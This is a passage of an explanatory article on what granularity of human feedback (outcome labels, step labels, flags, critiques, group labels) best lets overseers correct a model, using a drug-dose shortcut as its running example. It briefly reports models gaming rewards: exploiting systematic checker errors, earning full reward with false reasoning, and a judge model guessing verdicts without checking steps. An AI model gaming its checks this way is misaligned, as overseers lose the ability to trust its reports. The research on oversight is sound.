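# What granularity of human feedback gives overseers the most corrective leverage

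## What can an overseer say about a model's work?

Human feedback is information that people give about an AI system's behaviour so that its developers can change it. In the early 2020s it became a standard part of building large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of it is coarse. A person reads two whole answers and picks the better one, or marks a single answer right or wrong. People can also judge smaller parts, such as one line of a calculation, or explain in writing what went wrong. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that researchers have pursued these other kinds in less detail, and that they offer a richer learning signal but are more complicated to collect.

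*Granularity* is how precisely feedback locates a fault. An *overseer* is a person who judges a model's behaviour in order to change it, and an *annotator* is an overseer working through a batch of examples. Finer feedback usually takes an annotator longer to give, so whoever pays for it has to ask what benefit the extra time brings.

### A right answer with a wrong reason

A doctor prescribes a drug at 5 mg per kilogram of body weight per day for an adult who weighs 60 kg, and orders the daily amount split into three doses. A language model has to work out the size of each dose. It writes:

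1. The daily amount is 5 × 60 = 300 mg.
2. Divide by three, because adults take three doses.
3. 300 ÷ 3 = 100 mg per dose.

The answer is right, but the reason in step 2 is wrong. The number of doses comes from the doctor's order, not the patient's age. Given the same patient and an order for four doses, the model still answers 100 mg, when the right answer is 75 mg. A nurse who followed it would give 400 mg a day instead of 300. The model relies on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. If nearly every adult in the training data took three doses, "adult" usually predicted the right number.

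An *outcome label* is a verdict on the final result only. Here the label is "correct", so nobody who sees only the label could tell this answer from a sound one. On the four-dose order the label would be "incorrect", which shows that the model failed but not whether it misread the weight, misread the order or divided incorrectly.

With a *per-example flag*, the overseer marks a whole example as having something wrong with it or special about it, without saying what or where that is. A pharmacist might flag an answer because it looked odd. The developers then know only which example to look at.

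A *step label* is a verdict on one step of the model's written reasoning. Step 1 is correct and step 2 is incorrect. The verdict on step 3 depends on the marking rules. An annotator who judges each step by itself would pass it, because the division is right. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a DeepMind study of school arithmetic, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark only the first major mistake. They counted that step and every later step as incorrect, so step 3 would fail under their rule.

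Step labels have fixed boundaries. A *span annotation* generalizes them by marking any stretch of text or region of an image the overseer chooses. The overseer could underline only "because adults take three doses" and leave "divide by three" unmarked, since dividing by three is correct for this order.

A *rationale* is a span annotation on the input that shows which evidence should decide the answer. The overseer highlights "three doses" in the doctor's order and leaves "adult" unmarked. The rationale doesn't identify the model's mistake, so someone can find it only by comparing the highlighted words with what the model used.

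A *concept label* is a judgement about a feature that the model uses and people can name, and it applies wherever that feature appears. Here the overseer would judge that "the patient is an adult" should not affect the number of doses. This judgement also covers the four-dose order if the developers can find the feature inside the model or have built the model to produce its output from named features.

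Finally, in a *written critique*, the overseer explains in free text what is wrong and, often, why and how to fix it. For this answer, the overseer might write: "The number of doses comes from the order, not from the patient's age. You would get a four-dose order wrong. Read the number off the order before you divide."

Real models make mistakes much like the one in this simple example. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a benchmark of medical calculations that accepted any final number within 5% of the reference. One question asked for a patient's sodium level, corrected for high blood sugar. The right formula is 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100), or about 137.2. A model used 0.016 in place of 0.024 and forgot to subtract the 100, but the benchmark accepted its answer of 135.4. Wang and colleagues then had another language model check the formula, the patient's values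 and the arithmetic separately, and the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. They also tightened the numerical tolerance, so only part of that fall comes from bad reasoning behind acceptable answers. A strict enough check of the final number would also have caught the sodium error, but no check of the final number would catch the dose error on a three-dose order.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives a much higher figure. Across 10,734 written solutions from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, between 50% and 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model, came with flawed reasoning. Reasoning counted as flawed if it scored below 0.8 on a scale of reasoning quality, and a different cut-off would change these percentages. Because the models are far smaller than leading systems, the result is only weak evidence about the rate in large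 models, though it is good evidence that the problem is common in small ones.

Uesato and colleagues call the corresponding measure *trace error*, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong reasoning step. They report it separately from wrong final answers because developers can easily filter out bad reasoning when the final answer is wrong, but much less easily when it is right.

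### Location, explanation and reach

People call feedback "fine-grained" when it locates a fault precisely, when it gives a lot of information about the fault, or when it distinguishes the features behind many cases. These are separate properties, which we can call location, explanation and reach.

A step label on step 2 shows where the error is but explains almost nothing about it. A developer who sees "incorrect" beside that line could suspect the number three, the decision to divide, or the reason. The sentence "the number of doses comes from the order, not from the patient's age" explains the error completely but doesn't identify the step. The concept label doesn't locate the error in this answer either, but it applies to every order for an adult.

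| Kind of feedback | Location | Explanation | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | None | Right or wrong | This answer |
| Per-example flag | The whole example | None | This example |
| Step label | One step | Right or wrong | This answer |
| Span annotation | Chosen words | Little, unless the annotator adds a reason | This answer |
| Rationale | Words in the input | Which evidence should count | This order |
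| Concept label | A feature, wherever it appears | Whether the feature should count | Every case with the feature |
| Written critique | As precise as the writer makes it | What is wrong, often why and how to fix it | This answer, or more if the writer states a rule |

In the table, "reach" means the cases that the feedback itself covers. Training can extend any of these judgements to other cases, because models generalize from examples, but the overseer doesn't choose how far they generalize.

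A piece of feedback can also have both a location and an explanation. For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators marked passages they liked and picked a reason for each from a list, with entries such as "It states a useful fact" and "It draws a sensible conclusion".

The number of possible replies limits how much an overseer can explain. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and separate verdicts on three steps carry at most three. If the overseer names only the first mistake, there are four possible replies (step 1, 2, 3 or none), so the reply carries at most two bits. Free text has no practical limit on how much information it can carry.

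More information is useful only if it bears on what the developers want to learn. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, analyses a dataset with preferences, scores and written comments on the same answers. Preferences between two answers supplied most of the information needed to recover the annotators' combined preference, and scores and comments added little. This test favours preferences because its target is also a preference. The survey warns against reading the result as a general ranking, and says that locating an error in a chain of reasoning takes richer feedback than a single label or score.

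Most surveys separate granularity from other properties of feedback, though they define the categories differently. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the division used here. Its nine dimensions include the stretch of behaviour that feedback covers, whether it concerns a particular instance or a general feature, and how many values the overseer can choose from. None of these quite measures reach. A judgement about a feature usually covers more cases than a judgement about one action, but how many more depends on how often the feature occurs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) builds on the same framework and also separates granularity from abstraction. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the type of feedback,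 such as a rating or a correction, separately from its granularity.

### How feedback changes a model

A user who types the critique above into a conversation may well get a corrected answer. But *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that feedback at that stage leaves the model unchanged for future tasks. For a lasting correction, developers have to use the critique in training, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

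*Supervised fine-tuning* is the simplest kind of training. Developers collect texts they want the model to imitate and raise the probability the model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in those texts. Someone, or the model itself, can use a critique to rewrite step 2 as "Divide by three, because the order is for three doses", and the developers then train on the rewritten answer.

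Developers can also use feedback to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores outputs. When the feedback consists of comparisons, they usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Training then adjusts the scores to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible.

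Reward models can learn from labels on single answers too. An *outcome-supervised* reward model learns from outcome labels and a *process-supervised* one from step labels. In the experiment by Uesato and colleagues, both predicted "correct" or "incorrect" after every step but learned from different targets. For the dose answer, the outcome-supervised model's target would be "correct" at all three steps, because the developers copy the verdict on the final answer to each step. The process-supervised model's targets would be "correct", "incorrect" and "incorrect".

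In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a reward model or, where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, from that check, which serves as an automatic outcome label. Developers often subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because a reward model only approximates what people want and optimizing too hard against it can make the model worse. Lambert reports that many recent recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty.

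A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which part of the answer earned it. Working that out is called *credit assignment*. If "100 mg" earns full marks, the update makes all three steps more likely, including the claim that adults take three doses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that coarse feedback gives the person more context to judge from but makes credit assignment harder, while fine feedback is easier to learn from but often tedious to provide.

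Developers can also skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. Write π(A) for the probability that the model in training gives to the preferred answer, π₀(A) for the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it, and likewise for the rejected answer B. DPO minimizes

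−log σ( β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β controls how closely the method holds the model to its starting point. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from B towards A.

What the model can learn from a preference depends on how A and B differ. Suppose both end in 100 mg, with identical arithmetic, and only A takes the number three from the doctor's order. Then they differ only in their reasoning, so a plain preference for A conveys some of what a span annotation would. If A is also longer, the model may learn to write longer answers instead. The 2023 survey raises the same concern about reward models, which can attach the reward to the wrong feature because a comparison conveys so little information.

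### Corrective leverage

*Corrective leverage* is the reduction in a failure on new cases per hour of human feedback:

leverage = (failure rate before − failure rate after) / hours of feedback

Suppose a model gives the wrong dose on 20% of new orders. Ten hours of step labels lower that to 10%, a drop of one percentage point per hour. Two hours of concept labels lower it from 20% to 16%, or two points per hour. The concept labels have twice the leverage, although the step labels removed more of the failure. Another eight hours of concept labels might not keep reducing errors at the same rate, which matters to a developer who needs the failure gone.

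The choice of new cases matters as much as the hours. If every test order were for three doses, the model would score perfectly before and after training, so every kind of feedback would appear to have zero leverage. The test therefore has to include orders where the shortcut gives the wrong dose. The hours have to include the time an overseer spends looking for the fault, which can exceed the time spent marking it.

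An *unlocalized failure* is one that no particular step, passage or input region contains, or one that the overseer cannot locate. Suppose the model had written only "100 mg". It would still have used the shortcut, but the overseer would have no sentence to mark as the source of the failure. Or suppose it had written "the order is for three doses" in step 2 while still taking the three from the patient's age. An overseer would mark every step correct, because the text would contain no error. The problem would show up only with an order for four doses, and even then the overseer might be unable to find where the model went wrong.

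## What can a label on the final outcome correct?

Training on outcome labels can correct a step that nobody has looked at, provided the step changes the answer often enough. Suppose the dose model from the previous section is given an order for four doses, and the developers sample eight answers. Two use the number four from the order, reach the correct answer of 75 mg, and score 1. The other six assume three doses because the patient is an adult, reach 100 mg, and score 0.

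A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. The average here is 0.25, so every token in a right answer gets a weight of +0.75 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25. All eight answers first work out that the daily amount is 300 mg, and the weights for that line cancel: 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0. The weights don't cancel for the second step, so training makes "the order is for four doses" more likely and "adults take three doses" less likely, although no one has marked either line.

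On a three-dose order, all eight answers are 100 mg. Every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing. If one answer contains a division error, training reinforces all seven others, regardless of the reasoning behind dividing by three.

Outcome labels therefore favour the sound step more strongly when more of the training orders are for a number of doses other than three. If 5% are, a model that reads the order scores 1 on average and a model that uses the shortcut scores 0.95. If half are, the shortcut scores only 0.5. An overseer who suspects this shortcut may do better to write some four-dose orders than to mark up answers to three-dose ones.

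The model also has to succeed sometimes. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), a theoretical study, finds that a poor starting model can settle on bad solutions because correct intermediate steps don't lead to correct answers often enough. Suppose the dose model gets 300 ÷ 4 wrong nine times in ten. If it reads the order correctly in eight answers, there is still a 43% chance that all eight results are wrong, in which case it learns nothing from them about reading orders.

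### Answers that a program can check

Outcome labels are strongest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also lists games and simulation. Researchers call training on these labels reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* cites OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and the Kimi models as examples. A person writes a reference answer or a set of tests once, and the checker can then label any number of attempts. Corrective leverage is measured per hour of human feedback, and here those hours hardly grow with the number of labels.

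*VeriGate* (2026) adds that outcome rewards are hard to game when the checker is trustworthy, whereas a learned model that scores steps can be biased. But checkers can miss errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) audited 2,821 cases in which a program earned a reward that further testing called into question. The code was wrong in 47.6% of them, with a wide uncertainty interval (36% to 61%) because the cases cluster in particular tasks. In many of the others, the later test was at fault.

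*Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a model can learn to exploit a systematic error in a checker but not a random one. It also notes that what counts as an error depends on what the developer wants. If the aim is valid reasoning, every right answer with flawed steps is a false positive. The checker makes a systematic error with the dose shortcut, which it accepts on every three-dose order.

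Some flawed reasoning does disappear under this kind of training. *FAPO* (2025) used a language model to inspect correct answers from several models, and judged the reasoning unreliable in 20% to 40% of them. The share was highest early in training and fell markedly later. This decline would be expected if most flawed methods work on some problems and fail on others, as the dose shortcut fails once four-dose orders appear. But correct answers with flawed reasoning persisted throughout training, and they earned the same reward as those with sound reasoning. A rising score also does not show that the written steps produced the answer, as *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes.

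### Working out step rewards from totals

A shopper with enough receipts can work out what each item costs from the totals alone, as long as the items appear in different combinations. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved a similar result for outcome labels in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. A learner starts with a fixed collection of solutions, each with a total reward. It uses least squares to find a function r whose scores for single steps add up as closely as possible to the observed totals. It can then use those scores as if someone had labelled the steps.

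The theorem bounds how far this can go wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ c × H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|ℛ|/δ) / n )

where

- π is the *policy* under evaluation, meaning a rule for choosing each next step, such as a language model;
- J(π) is the average total reward that π really earns, and Ĵ(π) is the average that the fitted step scores predict for it;
- H is the number of steps in a solution;
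- n is the number of solutions with outcome labels;
- |ℛ| is the number of candidate scoring functions, one of which has to be the true one;
- δ is the chance that the bound fails, and c is a fixed constant;
- C measures coverage. For each situation and each step taken in it, divide how often π gets there by how often the policy that produced the data did. C is the largest of these ratios.

A number of outcome labels n proportional to H³ × C / ε², where H is the length of the solutions, is enough to bring the error below ε. Doubling the length multiplies this number by eight, which is a large increase but far from exponential growth. Learning from step labels already needs a number of examples proportional to C / ε² in the worst case. These two bounds are the basis for the claim that outcome labels are no harder to learn from than step labels, up to polynomial factors in length.

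C compares how common single steps are under the new and old policies. A more direct proof would compare whole solutions, but those ratios can be much larger. Suppose a new policy always takes the better of two options at each of ten steps, while the old policy chose between them with equal probability. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, no single step is more than twice as common under the new policy, so C = 2. The new policy's complete solution, however, is 2^10 = 1,024 times as common as it was under the old one. The proof avoids this larger ratio by using situations that many solutions share. If the fitted totals are accurate for most solutions that pass through a common situation, then the errors before and after that point can't vary much.

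All this assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. An annotator judging each step of the dose answer to the three-dose order by itself would score it 1, 0, 1, and would score a sound answer 1, 1, 1. The sums are 2 and 3, but the outcome label is "correct" for both. Step scores fitted to these labels must add up to the same total for both answers, so even with more labels on three-dose orders, the data can't favour the sound reason over the false one. Jia and colleagues mention catching bad steps that leave the result intact as an advantage of step labels. But their theorem is about earning the total reward, and a model can earn all of it with a false reason.

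A developer can always put a right-or-wrong verdict into the required form by assigning the whole reward to the last step and zero to the others. The assumption then holds, but the step scores add no information about step 2.

Developers can also score steps by experiment. They stop a solution after some step, have a model finish it many times, and count how often the answer is right. A step's *advantage* is how much it changes that success rate. On the four-dose order, suppose the model succeeds half the time from the end of step 1. Reading "four" from the order raises the success rate to 1, an advantage of +0.5, and assuming three lowers it to 0, an advantage of −0.5. Jia and colleagues prove that maximizing the sum of advantages leads to the same best policy as maximizing the outcome. Some developers instead score each step by the success rate after it, and the paper constructs a case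 where the resulting policy loses at least a third of the maximum reward. On the three-dose order, both reasons leave the success rate at 1, so both have an advantage of zero, and the experiment fails to detect the false reason, as the outcome label did.

In the later paper *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Fan Chen, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie study a learner that gathers its own data as it goes. They again find that good coverage makes outcome labels almost as informative as step rewards. But they also show that outcome labels can be inadequate even when solutions are short, by constructing a family of problems only two steps long. If d is the number of features that determine the reward, the number of attempts the learner needs is proportional to about d² with step rewards but grows exponentially in d with outcome labels alone.

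### How the signal fades with distance

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about long processes. It models both factory lines and chains of reasoning as a series of H steps. Step t may go wrong, later steps follow, and an inspector sees only whether the final product passes. Emadi analyzes how many of these final verdicts the inspector needs to tell a good step t from a bad one.

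Write Δ² for how different the work looks immediately after a good and a bad step t, measured by a standard statistical distance (the χ²-divergence). Each later step blurs the difference. The coefficient η, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of it that can survive one step. By the time of the final verdict, the difference is at most

η^(H−t) × Δ²

and the number of verdicts needed is roughly one divided by that quantity.

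Blurring happens when good and bad work can lead to the same result. Suppose work is either good or bad, and each later step has a 4% chance of switching it from one to the other. Then η = (1 − 2 × 0.04)², or about 0.85. If no step ever switched it, η would be 1 and the signal would never fade. Emadi argues that sampling from a language model at a higher temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, usually increases the blurring.

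Turning the formula round gives the *critical horizon*, the greatest distance from the outcome at which n verdicts can still tell a good step from a bad one:

critical horizon ≈ ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

Emadi's example is a semiconductor line with 50 stages, η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and 10,000 test wafers. The numerator is ln(2,000) ≈ 7.60 and the denominator is ln(1/0.85) ≈ 0.163, so the horizon is about 47 stages, or 48 if a total testing error of 10% is allowed. A fault at the very start of the line is therefore beyond the horizon. With η = 0.90, the denominator drops to 0.105 and the horizon rises to 72 stages, which is longer than the line.

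The example falls just short, as about 17,000 wafers would have been enough to make the first stage correctable. A line of 100 stages with the same blurring would need about 57 million.

Emadi says that final testing suffices when the horizon exceeds the length of the line. In general, though, the formula gives only a necessary condition. In one of the paper's simulations, a simple test fell to chance about 23 steps from the outcome, although the formula had predicted 26 steps.

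Sampling more answers to the same problem helps less than one might hope. If the results of W attempts have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth only

W / (1 + (W − 1) × ρ)

independent attempts. With ρ = 0.2, 500 attempts count as 5. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 among a language model's attempts at grade-school maths problems, and 16 attempts counted as 2.2. Some care is needed in reading this. Attempts that a model samples separately are independent once the problem is fixed, so extra ones do pin down its success rate on that problem. They say much less about how a kind of step fares across problems, which is what a correction has to improve. Even a genuine doubling of independent samples adds only about four stages to the horizon when η = 0.85.

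### Where to put checkpoints

Inspecting the work partway through, at stage 25, is far more effective than labeling only the final outcome, because no fault passes through more than 25 stages before someone looks. The number of samples needed for the first stage drops from about 17,000 to about 290.

If every stage blurs the signal equally, the best plan is to space checkpoints evenly, which minimizes the longest stretch without an inspection. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checkpoints, Emadi got a worst-case error of 0.41 with checkpoints at steps 5, 10 and 15, and 0.77 with them bunched at either end. If some stages blur the signal more than others, the best plan is to put each checkpoint as far after the previous one as the sample budget allows. This places checkpoints closer together where the signal fades fastest. An overseer with time to read only a few steps of a long solution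 should spread that reading out, or concentrate it where the model's next step varies most.

To keep the number of samples manageable, the number of checkpoints has to grow almost in proportion to length. A checkpoint can also catch errors only in what the inspector examines. An inspector who checks the intermediate number in the dose answer, but not the reason for it, will pass step 2.

Using checkpoints means combining several verdicts. Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards up, but one false step invalidates a proof. Suppose each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time, independently of the rest. The expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that all 100 are correct is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. A model that maximizes the sum can therefore become very good at producing solutions that are almost right but still wrong.

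Rewarding only solutions with every step correct gives a weak training signal early on, when there are hardly any such solutions. With 95% accuracy per step over 100 steps, the signal is about 0.6% as strong as under the sum. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and shifting gradually towards the all-correct criterion as the model improves.

In a small test of 50 solutions to grade-school problems, 8 reached a wrong answer even though at least 80% of their steps were rated correct. Six of the 8 had every step rated correct. The automatic rating checked only whether the intermediate calculations were consistent, so it missed errors in setting up the problem. The mismatch between step ratings and final answers therefore reflects the weak step checker at least as much as the adding of scores. A plain outcome label would have caught all 8 failures.

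### Why both theorems can hold

The theorem that outcome labels are nearly as good as step labels is compatible with the theorem that they are exponentially worse, because the two rest on different assumptions about coverage. Emadi argues that in long processes where any step can fail, the ratio C grows exponentially with length, which makes the bound from Jia and colleagues exponential too. Jia and colleagues acknowledge an important case of this. If a language model's situation is the entire text so far, the last situation contains the whole solution, so the ratio for single steps is as large as the ratio for whole solutions.

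Shared situations keep C small. If a learner recognizes that two differently worded answers have both reached "300 mg a day, four doses", it can pool what happened afterwards. It can then learn which late situations tend to end well, and after that which earlier ones lead to them. Emadi's bound counts only final verdicts, so it doesn't limit a learner that can do this. Neither proof shows how well language models recognize shared situations in texts that almost never repeat word for word, which is an empirical question.

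The theorems also serve different goals. Jia and colleagues want a policy that earns a high total, while Emadi wants to know whether a particular step was good. In the 50-stage example with η = 0.85, a fault at the start that is too faint to detect changes the final pass rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. A manufacturer who cares only about the pass rate loses little by missing one such fault, though many could add up, and an early fault will matter more once the later stages become reliable. An overseer who wants the reasoning to be sound can't ignore even a faint fault.

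### Training a judge of steps on outcome labels

Outcome labels can also train a model that judges other models' work. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called TIPS. A judge model receives a maths problem and a proposed solution. It writes out its reasoning, labels each step of the solution valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on whether the answer is correct. Its reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if not, and nobody checks the step labels. GRPO applies the weight computed from this reward to everything the judge wrote, so training reinforces close examination of the steps whenever it leads to better verdicts.

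The team trained judges on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels and tested them on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons at length before answering rose from 60.3 to 85.2 on the benchmark's F1 score, which combines accuracy on faulty and on sound solutions. A version without the long reasoning rose from 63.8 to 77.7. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, given only a prompt, scored about 79, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9. Two earlier methods that derive step scores from outcome labels reached 45.3 and 41.5 with the same kind of Qwen3 model, despite using 197,000 labels.

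Practice at solving problems didn't produce this gain. When Fan and colleagues trained the second Qwen3 model in the ordinary way, rewarding it for its own correct answers, its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. The gain seems to come from judging a solution that somebody else wrote.

Fan and colleagues explain the result with an inequality from information theory. In words, the information that the judge's reasoning carries about the steps is at least

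(uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning) − (a term that grows with the judge's error rate) − (uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the step labels are known)

Suppose the judge starts with no idea whether the answer is right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. It ends with a 10% error rate, which leaves at most 0.47 bits, and knowing the step labels would still leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the answer. Its reasoning must then contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. This guarantee is modest because a right-or-wrong outcome can never contribute more than 1 bit, while finding the first error in a ten-step solution means choosing among eleven possibilities, or about 3.5 bits if they are equally likely. The inequality shows why the judge should learn something about the steps, but only experiments show how well it learns to locate errors. That ability probably depends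 heavily on what the model could already do.

Training raised the judge's ProcessBench score by only 0.7 points when it had to give labels without written reasoning, compared with 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning. An older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept getting better at predicting the outcome while its step labels first improved and then got worse. It had apparently found a way to guess the verdict without fully checking the solution. On tasks where a model uses tools or searches for information, accuracy at finding the first error rose by only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a looser link between single steps and final success. Two annotators with doctoral-level training reviewed 60 of the judge's reports on maths solutions and found that it had identified the first error in 47 and explained it correctly in 38 of those.

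TIPS gets more use out of outcome labels than the earlier methods did, but its reward still doesn't depend on whether the judge assesses the steps correctly. For the answer to the three-dose order, the judge is rewarded for the verdict "correct", even though step 2 gives a false reason. A judge that notices the false reason and rejects the answer gets no reward. A judge that accepts the answer gets a reward of 1, whether it marks step 2 invalid or marks every step valid.

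## What does flagging individual examples add?

A flag can record a doubt that an outcome label can't. For example, a pharmacist can flag the dose model's answer to the three-dose order even though 100 mg is correct, without knowing that the problem is in the reasoning.

Even one such flag can separate answers that outcome labels score equally. Suppose the model samples eight answers, all of them 100 mg. Two get the number of doses, three, from the order, and six get it from the patient's age. If the pharmacist flags one of the six and the developers lower its score from 1 to 0, the average score falls to 0.875. Under GRPO, every token in the flagged answer then gets a weight of −0.875, and every token in the others gets +0.125. Across the eight answers, the weights for "adults take three doses" add up to 5 × 0.125 − 0.875 = −0.25, and those for "the order is for three doses" add up to 2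 × 0.125 = +0.25. Training now favours the sound reason, although nobody labelled it as sound.

It also pushes against anything else unique to the flagged answer. If that answer was the only one to open with a greeting, the greeting gets the full −0.875, which is 3.5 times the push against the false reason. Flagging all six answers changes the push to −1.5 against the false reason and −0.25 against the greeting. Flags can therefore correct a fault that the overseer hasn't identified, but only if the overseer consistently flags answers that share the fault and little else.

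In supervised fine-tuning, developers can multiply each example's loss by a weight w and minimize the sum. Setting w to 0 removes a flagged example, a value between 0 and 1 makes it count less, and a value above 1 makes it count more. Developers can also keep the example's question and replace its answer. Flags can mark group membership as well as faults. For example, flagging an order as "adult, four doses" puts it in the group where the shortcut fails.

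### Marking the cases where a shortcut fails

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard test of such group labels, a dataset called Waterbirds. Its images are photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, and a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, the smallest group. A classifier that relies only on the background therefore does well on average, so the telling measure is *worst-group accuracy*, its lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background.

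Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, instead minimizes

max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

Suppose 95 of 100 dose orders are for three doses. A model that always assumes three is wrong on the other five, so its error is 5% overall but 100% on that group. A second model reads each order but makes other mistakes, and is wrong on 6% of each group. Average error favours the first model, while group DRO favours the second because its worst-group error is lower.

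At first the method barely helped. A large network can memorize its training data, including the 56 awkward images, so the loss is close to zero in every group and minimizing the largest loss has little effect. On CelebA, where a network predicts hair colour and blond men are rare, ordinary training and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues then stopped training early, before the network could memorize the data. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 88.3% on CelebA and 86.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 25.0% and 6.7% for ordinary training that was also stopped early.

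Group DRO needs a group label on every training example, which means 162,770 labels for CelebA. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) replaced those labels with a guess based on a model's errors. They trained one model briefly, collected the training examples it got wrong, and trained a second model that saw those examples many times. Across four datasets, this closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

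People still had to label groups in a smaller validation set, which Liu and colleagues used to choose settings such as when to stop training the first model. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 86.7% to 62.5%. But they needed few labels. On Waterbirds, 119 labeled images were enough, though half as many were not.

The second model's improvement also came from the mix of groups in the images it trained on more often, rather than from the particular images. Only 19% of these Waterbirds images came from the worst group, which makes up 1.2% of the data. Replacing each of the repeated images with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by just 0.7 percentage points. An overseer who labels groups can therefore use any examples that break the shortcut, without searching for the worst mistakes.

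### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier's last layer scores each class by weighting the features computed by earlier layers. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that a network relying on a shortcut has often learned the valid features too, but gives them too little weight. They trained a network on bird images whose background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on images that mixed birds and backgrounds, but 94% when the birds were on a plain grey background. The network had learned to recognize the birds without any counterexamples, helped by earlier training on a large, general photo collection.

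Their method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the earlier layers fixed and replaces the last one with a new one trained on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The table gives worst-group accuracies from their comparison. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify how two sentences relate, and the shortcut is negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to classify whether a comment is toxic, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups.

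| Method | Where it needs group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

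Retraining one layer takes minutes, and it roughly matched group DRO with far fewer labels. However, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

The new last layer can use only what the earlier layers have kept. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an image classifier, the share of its decisions based on shape rather than texture rose from 21% to 34%, while training a whole network on images without natural texture gave 81%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) that networks sometimes discard a key attribute before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy by retraining on features from every layer.

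Later work also found that the method's leverage comes from group balance, which retraining can use with little compute. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of the training and retraining sets separately, and found significant gains only when the retraining set was better balanced than the training set. Some researchers had reported gains even when the retraining set was as unbalanced as the original data, which suggested that group labels were unnecessary. But the methods that seemed to work without group labels were balancing the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first model got wrong.

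For the dose model, an overseer could label a few hundred orders by patient and number of doses without reading any answers. But someone has to suspect the shortcut first to know which groups to label. These experiments used classifiers that choose among a few classes, so they are only indirect evidence about models that write out their reasoning.

### Finding the labels that did the damage

Sometimes the faulty examples are the human feedback itself. An *influence function* estimates how much some quantity would change if one training example counted slightly more. If L is a reward model's error on a small set of trusted comparisons, the influence of training example i is

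−(gradient of L)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on example i)

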